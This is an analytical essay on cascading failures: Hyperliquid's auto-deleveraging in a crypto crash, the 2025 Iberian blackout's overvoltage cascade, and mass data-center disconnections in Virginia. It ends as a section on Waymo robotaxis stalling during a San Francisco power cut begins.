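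According to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, argued that deleveraging had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing their shorts at good prices. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a forensic study by Jia and colleagues, which similarly found that the exchange closed many shorts near the bottom, just before prices recovered. Yan and Chitra may both be right, because Chitra values the positions no more than five seconds after each round, which leaves out most of the recovery. Losing a short may have benefited a trader who held nothing else, but not a hedged trader who then sold coins at the bottom.

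Two later papers look for better rules. In one of them, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) note that Hyperliquid used autodeleveraging, supposedly a last resort, 16 times in 12 minutes. A fixed queue can repeat the same error each time, so they tested rules that adjust after each round. The best of these cut the excess to $3 million. However, the test replayed the actual prices, which assumes that traders would not have reacted to the new rule, and it measured the excess in much the same way as Chitra's earlier work.

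Campbell and colleagues ask how an exchange should close positions to be safest if prices move again. For a single coin, they conclude that it should reduce the position with the highest leverage until its leverage matches the next highest, then reduce both together, and so on. Suppose three traders with $1,000 each have shorts of $10,000, $6,000 and $2,000, and the exchange has to close $8,000. This rule leaves positions of $4,000, $4,000 and $2,000, so the highest leverage is 4:1. A queue that starts with the largest position leaves $2,000, $6,000 and $2,000, with one trader still at 6:1.

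For accounts with several coins, Campbell and colleagues' method reduces well-hedged portfolios less. This is the most direct answer to the problem of the half-closed hedge, although an exchange can only see positions on its own books. When they applied the method to Hyperliquid's data, they found that the exchange had tended to close accounts completely, with little regard to leverage. They acknowledge the objection that after a fall in prices the shorts are already in profit and may pose little danger to the exchange.

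### Borrowing, Binance or a stress test

Xu blames Binance's USDe promotion for the crash, according to DL News' *Binance campaign triggered October crypto collapse, says OKX CEO*. The timing of the liquidations is evidence against this. Binance says about 75% of the day's liquidations came before 21:36, when the three tokens started to fall sharply. Binance has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amberdata's data show a similar pattern, with 79% of liquidations before 21:30. USDe's fall therefore cannot have started the crash, though it made the later part worse for Binance's customers. Binance paid $283 million to users whose collateral had lost its value, and two days later announced another $300 million for users with forced liquidations, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

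Binance's transfer problems are more likely to have had a wider effect, because they began two minutes before prices hit bottom. They may have stopped traders from adding margin or bringing in money to buy. But they too came after the worst minute of liquidations. The order of events best fits the explanation that Galaxy and FTI Consulting prefer, which is heavy borrowing in a market that quickly ran out of buyers.

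Others described the day as a test that the market had passed. That is fair for USDe, which Ethena kept redeeming throughout. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* also credits Hyperliquid with staying online while some smaller exchanges went down for minutes at a time. That description is less convincing for the market as a whole, because exchanges stayed solvent partly at the expense of traders who had bet correctly or hedged. Two months later, open interest was still more than 40% below its October high.

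No single safeguard clearly ended the fall. By 21:20 forced liquidations had closed many of the positions with the most borrowing, and Hyperliquid was closing others without selling anything in the market. Prices were also low enough to attract buyers, including Hyperliquid's own vault, a pool of money that takes over failing positions. According to Cryptonewz, the vault made about $40 million in an hour by buying at deep discounts and selling as prices recovered.

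## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The blackout began with voltage that was too high. Automatic safeguards against a shortage of power, which large blackouts usually involve, could not stop it.

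ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The slides from the press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the main figures. A Spanish government committee had already reconstructed the last seconds before the blackout in detail in a June 2025 report, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office.

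### Voltage, reactive power and the N-1 rule

Frequency is normally almost the same everywhere in a connected grid, and it shows whether generation matches demand. Voltage varies from place to place, like the pressure in a water pipe. Spain's largest lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Operators treated 380 to 420 kV as normal, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.

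Voltage depends heavily on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between the equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). A surplus raises the voltage nearby and a shortage lowers it.

A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces grows with the square of the voltage, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A line that produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 40 has a surplus of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 10 and the surplus rises to 50. Surplus reactive power raises the voltage, so voltage tends to be high when lines carry little power, as they often do in Spain on mild spring days.

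Other equipment has to absorb the surplus reactive power. Operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that each absorb a set amount. Conventional power plants can absorb more as the voltage rises. Spanish wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, but only in a fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage.

High voltage can damage equipment, so protection relays disconnect a plant if the voltage passes a limit. According to La Moncloa, plants on the 400 kV grid had to stay connected indefinitely up to 435 kV and for an hour up to 440 kV. Power Magazine describes the requirement as 435 or 440 kV, depending on the plant's age. By either account, the operator could let the voltage rise to within 5 kV of the point where plants were free to disconnect.

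Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. They simulate each loss in turn and check that the remaining elements stay within their limits. The Iberian grid met the rule that morning. Red Eléctrica (2026), which operates Spain's grid, points out that every analysis in the panel's report showed the system meeting its security criteria.

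The rule makes sense if failures are independent, but it gives much less protection if a single rise in voltage can disconnect several plants.

### The oscillations and their damping

Voltage in Spain began to vary sharply at about 10:30. The government committee found that solar output had dropped abruptly on a sunny morning, and considered prices the most plausible reason. Short-term electricity prices had fallen to about −€10 per megawatt-hour, so producers could earn money by generating less. As the plants generated less, the lines carried less current and the plants absorbed less reactive power, and both changes raised the voltage.

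In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage also swung up and down rhythmically. The first large oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 swings per second. Red Eléctrica traces it to a power plant in the province of Badajoz, and Power Magazine attributes it to unstable converters, the electronics that connect solar panels and similar sources to the grid. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, at about 0.2 swings per second, and was a well-known type in which whole regions of the European grid swing against each other. The first oscillation may have provoked it.

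Engineers describe how fast an oscillation dies out by its damping ratio, ζ. Each swing is

e<sup>−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)</sup>

times the size of the one before. With a damping ratio of 5%, each swing is 73% as large as the last, and an oscillation at 0.2 swings per second halves in about 11 seconds. With a ratio of 1%, halving takes 55 seconds. At zero the swings stay the same size, and below zero they grow until something disconnects.

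The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. They reconnected lines, reduced Spain's exports to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. Both oscillations died out. But more lines were now sharing less power, so each line carried less current and the grid had a larger surplus of reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they did not reconnect them in time.

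ENTSO-E considers the damping measures successful. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical. EPRI, an American research institute, estimated damping ratios close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the operators had treated the symptoms and left the cause in place. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The criticism about the cause is fair, since oscillations kept coming back. The damping ratios are weaker evidence for the first oscillation, because a faulty plant that keeps pushing the grid back and forth will make the damping look close to zero even in a healthy grid. (Whether oscillations like these could serve as an alarm is a separate matter.)

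### Ninety seconds

At 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages were below 420 kV. Voltages rose throughout the next minute, as large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller plants reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons, which removed another 208 MW. Local networks drew about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off.

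ENTSO-E and the government committee give the following times for the rest:

- 12:32:57: A transformer near Granada disconnected, and with it 355 MW of wind and solar power.
- 12:33:16: Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 MW. The last voltage reading there was 434 kV.
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, a loss of 928 MW.
- 12:33:18.4: Another plant disconnected at 443.8 kV, more than the rules required it to withstand.
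- 12:33:19.6: The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:20.5: The lines to Morocco disconnected.
- 12:33:21.5: The last alternating-current line to France disconnected.
- 12:33:24: The direct-current link to France stopped.
- 12:33:30: There was no voltage left on the Spanish mainland grid.

The three big losses add up to 2,010 MW, and the 208 MW and 317 MW lost in the minute before bring the total to about 2.5 GW by 12:33:18. The true figure may be higher, because ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, notes that the fall in frequency implied a third loss of more than 1,100 MW. The 2.5 GW is about a tenth of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. It is also less than the 3 GW that Europe's reserves are meant to cover, although that power would have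 had to come through a few lines from France. The loss of reactive power absorption was more dangerous than the loss of generation.

### How each disconnection led to the next

The Granada transformer was delivering 355 MW to the grid and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When it disconnected, losing the 355 MW had little effect, since exports to France fell and the frequency recovered within about three seconds. But the 165 Mvar stayed on the grid as a surplus and raised the voltage. The fall in exports, about 450 MW, added to this surplus because lines across Spain carried less current and so produced more surplus reactive power themselves. Within three seconds, some parts of the grid were above 430 kV. Nineteen seconds after the first loss, the relays in Badajoz disconnected their plants, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again. The third loss followed just over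 a second later.

The formula *s*/(1 − *g*) applies to this positive feedback. Suppose each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.5 kV, and each extra kilovolt pushes one more plant past its relay's limit. Then *g* is 0.5, and an initial rise of 2 kV ends at 4 kV. If each extra kilovolt pushes three plants past their limits, *g* is 1.5 and the voltage keeps rising until few plants are left. Spanish rules let plants disconnect above 435 or 440 kV, so many relays probably had limits not far above those levels. A grid at 410 kV could therefore settle after a disturbance that would have made it collapse at 434 kV.

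Four weaknesses made the loop stronger or left it unchecked.

Spanish regulations tied the reactive power of thousands of separately owned wind and solar plants to their output, so the plants all responded in the same way. Engineers call this rule fixed power factor. If such plants absorb 20 Mvar for every 100 MW they generate, cutting their output by 500 MW leaves an extra 100 Mvar on the grid, and the plants still running do not absorb more to compensate. Most of them could have done so. According to La Moncloa, renewable plants had been able to adjust to the voltage for years, but the regulations neither required nor allowed it.

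The transformer at Granada disconnected when the main grid there was at only 417.9 kV, which was within even the stricter Portuguese limit. The relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in a local network that several plants shared. A transformer might hold such a network at 235 kV while the main grid is at 395 kV. If the main grid then jumped to 418 kV before the transformer could adjust, the local voltage would rise in proportion, to about 249 kV. A relay with a limit of 245 kV would disconnect every plant behind it, while the operator saw a normal reading on the main grid. The panel found other relays with limits below the required level, and some that acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

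The third weakness was that shunt reactors were switched by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed a good deal of the surplus reactive power, but a person had to decide to connect each reactor and then do it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching operations that affected voltage that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. Manual switching was adequate for voltages that drift over several minutes, but on 28 April the operators had 19 seconds between the first and second big losses of generation.

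Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor most rooftop solar systems under 1 MW. The investigating panel had to infer what happened to them from two inverter manufacturers' data, which showed systems switching off as the voltage rose. When a rooftop system switches off, the house draws its power from the main grid. Less power then flowed along the long lines out of the south-west, so the voltage on those lines rose.

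The evidence for this sequence is good overall but patchy in detail. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that many plant owners had no recordings of the faults and that the exact order of some events is uncertain. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish why most of the units disconnected. The loop itself is in little doubt, because the voltage rose after each large loss, as physics predicts, but it is much less certain how many relays acted improperly.

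### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding disconnects electricity users in stages as the frequency falls. In Britain in August 2019 it stopped the fall, at the cost of leaving many customers without power. (Large users can also disconnect on their own, as data centers in Virginia have done.)

Spain's load-shedding system worked as designed. As the frequency fell past 49.5 and then 49.3 Hz, relays disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps that store water for hydroelectric plants. From 49.0 Hz down to 48.0 Hz, they disconnected other users in six stages, all within a second and a half. After the last stage, the frequency fell more slowly for about half a second, then fell faster again as more power plants disconnected.

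Load shedding failed because high voltage was causing the low frequency. Plants were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and cutting demand did not lower it. The government committee concluded that load shedding may even have raised the voltage. With fewer users connected, the lines carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power. EPRI also warns that load shedding can worsen overvoltage in a grid with poor voltage control.

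The readings fit this explanation. One site recorded 456 kV just after the first stage of shedding began, another recorded 465 kV just after the last, and a line disconnected at 485 kV less than a second later. But the readings come from different places, and plants were disconnecting the whole time, so nobody can tell from them how much the shedding raised the voltage. When shedding began, the voltage was already well above the level plants were required to withstand, so the shedding did not cause the collapse, though it may have sped it up.

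More inertia would not have helped much either. Inertia comes from the heavy spinning parts of conventional plants, which slow changes in frequency. After the blackout, many commentators blamed solar power for a lack of inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with significantly more inertia. This makes sense because slowing the fall in frequency does not lower the voltage.

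Even the incident classification system was designed for slower events. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the European scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. So Spain officially had no overvoltage violation that day, as an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) shows.

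The direct-current link to France had a similar problem. The operators had set it to export at a constant rate to damp the oscillations, and it was still sending about 1,000 MW to France while Spain's grid was running out of power. The government committee thinks a different setting would at most have slowed the collapse.

Nothing stopped the cascade inside Spain and Portugal, but it did not spread across Europe. Once the Iberian grid was out of step with the rest of Europe's, power surged back and forth over the French border. Spain went from importing 3,807 MW to exporting 5,587 MW in less than a second. Relays, the only safeguard suited to this danger, detected the surges and decoupled the two grids by disconnecting the lines. Apart from a small area of southern France, the rest of the continent was hardly affected.

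### Renewables, conventional plants or the operator

The blackout set off a political dispute almost immediately. It raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government and some experts denied that either had put the grid at risk (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The government committee looked for signs of a cyberattack and found none.

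Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", according to Science Media Centre España. This is right about the technology, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules let them, but it is less complete as an account of Spain in 2025. Spain had added a great deal of solar power without using it to control voltage. The first plants to disconnect were almost all wind and solar. They were running under a rule that made voltage swings worse, and on a sunny day they took the place of conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage.

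Red Eléctrica blames the power plants. It counts at least nine incorrect disconnections while the voltage on the main grid was within its limits, and argues that a grid built to survive one failure cannot be expected to survive nine. It has a point about the relays, but by calling the event "N-9" it treats the disconnections as nine separate failures, when they were largely responses to the same rise in voltage. EPRI notes that in earlier months the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that plants and users had often disconnected as a result. Those episodes had usually passed without a blackout, so high voltage alone does not explain 28 April, but they gave some warning that plants were liable to disconnect together.

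Red Eléctrica also blames conventional plants for absorbing too little reactive power, and the panel's evidence supports it on this point. Spanish rules required these plants to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large ones did not. But the rules did not specify how fast a plant should respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target. Some plants seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, sees this as a sign that regulation had fallen behind how the grid was run.

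The power companies, in turn, blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. A plant in Andalusia that was due to help control the voltage on 28 April became unavailable the evening before. Another plant replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. Only one was running in the south, where the voltage rose most, and the government committee found that it behaved visibly differently from the others. After the oscillations Red Eléctrica ordered another plant in the area to start, but the plant needed an hour and a half to do so.

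The panel found in simulations that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Both sides can cite this result because it doesn't settle who should have provided that capacity. Red Eléctrica stresses the scenario in which conventional plants absorb more. But the grid would have benefited in much the same way if the operator had scheduled an extra plant in the right place, if the idle reactors had connected automatically, or if the regulator had let solar plants respond to the voltage.

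Red Eléctrica went too far when it announced that the panel had confirmed that the company "did not fail", because ENTSO-E states that the report does not assign liability to anyone. EPRI's review contradicts itself by disclaiming any opinion on causes and then concluding that operating practices were among them. The government committee criticized both the operator's scheduling and the plants' performance. Its account is the most convincing of the three, although the government had an interest in keeping attention away from the regulations.

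### Recommendations and progress

Most of the panel's recommendations address a specific link in the loop:

| Weakness on 28 April | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants ignored the voltage | Have them adjust their reactive power to it wherever possible |
| People had to switch reactors by hand | Switch them automatically |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kV | Apply the European limit of 420 kV |
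| Relays disconnected plants too early | Check their settings, and investigate every unexpected disconnection |
| Rooftop solar switched off | Require small systems to ride through high voltage |
| Load shedding responded only to frequency | Add defenses against fast changes in voltage |

The lower voltage limit may be the most valuable of these, because it would restore a margin of at least 15 kV before plants may disconnect, whatever starts the next disturbance. But the operator will have to pay for more equipment or more running plants to hold the voltage down. Better relay settings are cheaper, but a very large number of owners have to adopt them, a problem that also slowed the German solar retrofit.

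None of the recommended measures needs new technology, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to follow them up. Red Eléctrica had made 15 recommendations of its own in June 2025. The main one was a voltage control service that would include every type of generation (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It has also run the grid under stricter security standards since the blackout. In March 2026 it said that many of the panel's measures were already in place or under way in Spain, without saying which, and promised to study whether the others were feasible.

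ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, but Power Magazine reports that the panel found very similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. It also reports that two of the panel's recommendations are amended versions of ones from the investigation of that incident. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

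## The data-center disconnections in Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Three times, a fault on a single power line there led many of them to switch to their own backup supplies at almost the same moment. The grid therefore lost users, whereas in Spain it had lost power plants. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW on 10 July 2024, a similar amount on 17 February 2025, and nearly 4,000 MW on 22 July 2026.

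The grid held each time. But these losses were outside the range it was designed for. NERC's *Incident Review* of the 2024 event notes that planners had prepared for large losses of generation, but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's grids.)

### How a data center leaves the grid

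When lightning or broken equipment causes a short circuit on a power line, the voltage nearby drops sharply until relays disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second, which can be too long for computers. Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that data-center owners told NERC they design to the ITIC curve, an industry guideline for how deep and how long a voltage dip computer equipment should withstand. The curve covers a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds, and a drop to 70% of normal for half a second.

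Data centers therefore have an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, between the grid and the computers. When the incoming voltage leaves a set range, the UPS switches the computers to batteries almost instantly. If the voltage soon recovers, the UPS switches them back to the grid. If not, a diesel generator starts and takes over before the batteries run out. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries to supply power while the engine starts. Staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

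Many sites also have a control that counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it typically keeps the site on its backup supply until someone reconnects it manually. This is probably because repeated dips suggest a problem on the grid, and each switch to backup drains some of the battery.

These settings make sense for a single building. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer who designs data-center power systems, writes that switching to batteries costs nothing, while losing a rack of computers "costs everything". One site's switch also has little effect on the grid, since a 50 MW site accounts for about 0.05% of the demand on PJM, which serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. Like the German solar switches, the settings are safe only as long as few others respond in the same way at the same time.

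### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line after 42 milliseconds, as they should.

Many faults are temporary, so utilities use automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line shortly after a fault and disconnects it again if the fault is still there. This line's controls made three attempts from each end, with both ends making their first attempt together. Because the fault was permanent, these attempts caused five more voltage dips. Relays cleared every fault correctly, and no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. But the voltage near the data centers fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time, far outside the ITIC curve.

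About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the dip counters. According to Bauer, the total loss of about 1,500 MW was spread over roughly 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 MW. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of this demand.

With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz (American grids run at 60 Hz) and the voltage to 7% above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise the voltage by supplying reactive power.

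The reclosing controls and the dip counters each worked as designed, but nobody had checked how they would work together. A small change to either would have prevented most of the loss. No 60-second period that evening contained more than four dips, so counters set to five would not have locked any site onto backup. The counters would also never have reached three if the utility had waited more than a minute after each pair of dips before trying again, though lines with temporary faults would then have returned to service more slowly.

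NERC published its review in January 2025 and advised utilities to consider data centers when setting up reclosing. The second event occurred in February 2025.

### Two waves on 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire on another 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve holding it. Dominion Energy, the local utility, thinks badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. Relays cleared the first fault and each later one within 50 milliseconds, and PJM found no faulty relays or stuck breakers.

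The table compares the timing of the 2024 and 2026 events. The 2026 times come from Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

| Time since first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reclosing attempt | 0.5 s | Within about 1 s |
| Second attempt, from each end | 16 s and 21 s | 16 s and 21 s |
| Third attempt, from each end | 76 s and 82 s | 76 s and 81 s |
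| Main loss of demand | 1,260 MW at 16 s | 2,970 MW at 24 s |
| Second wave | None reported | 1,099 MW at 91 s |

Two years after the first event, the line reclosed on nearly the same schedule. Dip counters were probably involved again, since the first wave came soon after the third and fourth dips, but neither company has confirmed this. PJM says only that the loss was probably due to how the sites ride through voltage disturbances. The data centers returned within 30 minutes, not hours, so either fewer sites were locked onto backup or their staff had become quicker at reconnecting.

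Dominion and PJM attribute the second wave to positive feedback. When the first sites disconnected, the lines carried less power and the voltage rose, as it did in Spain. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, more data centers then disconnected in response to the high voltage. If that is right, each megawatt that disconnected in the first wave led another 0.37 MW to disconnect, so *g* in the formula *s*/(1 − *g*) was about 0.37. At the same ratio, a third wave would have removed about 400 MW. The timeline shows no third wave, perhaps because capacitor banks were disconnecting by then.

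However, the line's last two reclosing attempts came 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, so the new dips may have caused some of that wave. Only recordings from the sites could distinguish the two causes. The cause matters because better counter settings would prevent a wave caused by dips, but not one caused by high voltage.

### Why the waves add up to more than the net fall

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW. But demand fell by 3,779 MW across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and by 3,869 MW in Dominion's area, according to Dominion's figures. Neither company explains the gap of 200 to 300 MW.

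The two figures probably differ because the waves count only the load that disconnected, while the net fall compares total demand at two moments. Some sites may have switched back to the grid between the waves, as a battery UPS does once the voltage recovers. Other customers may also have been using more power, since demand usually rises on a summer morning. If 4,069 MW disconnected and these two effects added back 200 MW, the net fall would be 3,869 MW.

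The records also conflict. PJM's lowest reading is from 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave, but by then demand had fallen by about 800 MW more than the first wave can explain. At least one of the clocks or estimates must be wrong, and the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about 3,800 MW".

### Why the grid held, and what a larger loss might do

PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a grid that covers most of the eastern United States and part of Canada. The surplus power flowed to neighboring systems, and PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds. The frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz. PJM then reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30.

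The high voltage had to be corrected locally. Power plants automatically absorbed reactive power, including 266 Mvar at one nearby plant. Several capacitor banks disconnected, some automatically, and two shunt reactors were connected by 7:59:55.

Frequency is unlikely to be the first thing to fail in a grid of this size. If it kept rising in proportion to the lost demand, PJM would have to lose about 50,000 MW, half its demand that morning, for frequency to reach 61.2 Hz, the top of the range in which PJM wants data centers to run normally. This is only a rough guide because, as Savalia points out, power plants already at their minimum output cannot go any lower.

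Smaller grids can withstand only much smaller losses of demand. Owens, who runs a data platform on energy and AI, describes eight events in Texas between 2020 and 2023 in which a large industrial site dropped 400 to 700 MW after nearby faults. The grid frequency there reached about 60.11 Hz, higher than after the loss of nearly 4,000 MW in Virginia. In Ireland, the data-center demand lost after faults grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

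Voltage is the greater danger in Virginia because demand is concentrated there. The two main groups of data centers have peak demands of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, so the load lost in the two waves equaled nearly two thirds of their combined peak. A larger loss could push the voltage high enough to disconnect more data centers, or even power plants. If power plants disconnected, the surplus of power could quickly become a shortage. In draft rules, PJM (2026) lists cascading loss of load and voltage collapse among the risks that would justify making a site comply early.

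Reconnecting the data centers could also cause a power shortage if several thousand megawatts of demand returned at once after operators had reduced generation. This did not happen after the 2024 event, but NERC warns that it could if sites reconnect without coordination.

PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts that up to 30 GW more will connect by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). A single fault affects only the sites near it, so the risk depends more on how many of the new sites are close together than on their total load.

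### An ordinary fault and a shared setting

The faults were routine, and the relays worked correctly each time. The only faulty equipment was on the line, unlike in the British power cut of 2019. Because the data centers all responded in the same way, an ordinary fault caused the largest sudden transfer of demand that PJM has ever recorded.

Savalia traces this to companies copying designs from campus to campus as the industry grew. Thousands of nearly identical devices now measure the same voltage and respond at the same moment. Engineers who protect power lines avoid this by staggering their relays, so that the one nearest the fault acts first and the others wait. Nobody staggered the devices across data centers, because the original designs date from when the industry was too small to affect the grid.

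NERC found several types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in the affected area, with control settings that varied by supplier and owner. This variety gave little protection because owners had added similar voltage-dip counters to different types of equipment. In 2024, a shared counter setting and a shared location were enough for a common-mode failure.

Solar plants had failed in a similar way a decade earlier. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. Relays cleared them normally, but about 1,200 MW of solar power stopped after one of them, even though that fault had not cut any solar plant off from the grid. NERC's investigation found that many inverters had misread the brief voltage distortion as a dangerous fall in frequency and disconnected at once. Others had stopped supplying power because the voltage was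 low.

The remedy for the misread frequency was mostly to change settings, such as by adding a delay before disconnecting. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019, and mandatory standards came later. Owens reports that a large user, the industrial site in Texas, also rode through faults better after changes to its motor drives and internal controls. This is encouraging, but a single site is much easier to fix than an industry with many owners and suppliers.

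### The rules and the cost

On 4 May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked grid companies to collect data centers' protection settings, install fault recorders, and ensure that correctly cleared faults do not cause a loss of computing demand. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalize them for doing nothing. An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites.

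On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and asked for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The first standards cover matters such as data and connection requirements. Minimum ride-through requirements, which would address the problem most directly, are not due until 2027.

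The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kV. NERC's May alert had mentioned a threshold of 20 MW. The 50 MW threshold could leave a gap, since the 2024 event involved an average of only 25 MW at each connection point. The size of the gap depends on how many of those points belong to the same site.

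Texas moved faster, and its ride-through rules won final approval on 9 July 2026 and took effect on 1 August. A site must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering from a dip. But *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that the rules exempt sites that were already running or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and that some requirements are not fully enforced until 2028. A NERC working group has proposed the Texas rules as a baseline for the whole continent (Henry, *Large Load Risk*). If other regions also copied the exemption, most of the sites that disconnected in Virginia could keep their settings.

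PJM's proposal is stricter in this respect. PJM filed it with FERC on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

PJM Inside Lines states that the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. The September draft supports this, at least for the first wave. It would require sites to ride through even the deepest dips for 250 milliseconds, about four times as long as the longest dip in 2024. It would also ban sites from switching to backup solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If a site's equipment needs a counter, the site would have to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

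A single failed line produced six voltage dips in 90 seconds in 2024 and again in 2026. A storm that damaged two lines at about the same time could produce more. Another utility in PJM's area, AEP, requires large users to ride through only two voltage disturbances in a row, so a site that disconnects on the third would comply.

The draft offers less protection against a wave of disconnections caused by high voltage. Sites would have to stay connected for only one second when voltage is 10% to 20% above normal, and could disconnect immediately at higher voltages. Operators would still have to bring the voltage down quickly.

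Savalia, who stresses that these are personal views, gives the most detailed account of what ride-through would require of owners. They would have to let disturbances reach further into their buildings, which would put the computers at greater risk, and test sites at unusual voltages with the computers running. Some fixes are simple changes to settings, but others need new software from suppliers or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot comply.

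These costs justify giving owners time and allowing exceptions for equipment that cannot comply, but they do little to justify keeping the dip counters, which Savalia also wants to retire. Savalia also reasonably asks utilities to publish the reclosing schedules of the lines that feed data centers, because owners cannot adapt their settings to a sequence they do not know.

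## The Waymo stoppages in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis share a single backup, a pool of remote workers who respond to requests from the cars, whereas the data centers in Virginia each had their own backup supply. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The cars sent more requests than the workers could answer, and some waited in the road, in the way of fire crews and an ambulance.

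Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, uses driving software that relies heavily on machine learning, so its cars are learned agents, unlike the relays and trading programs in the earlier cases. The stoppages came from the procedure the cars use to ask people for help, and there is no sign that the cars misread the dark signals.

### What a car does at a dark signal

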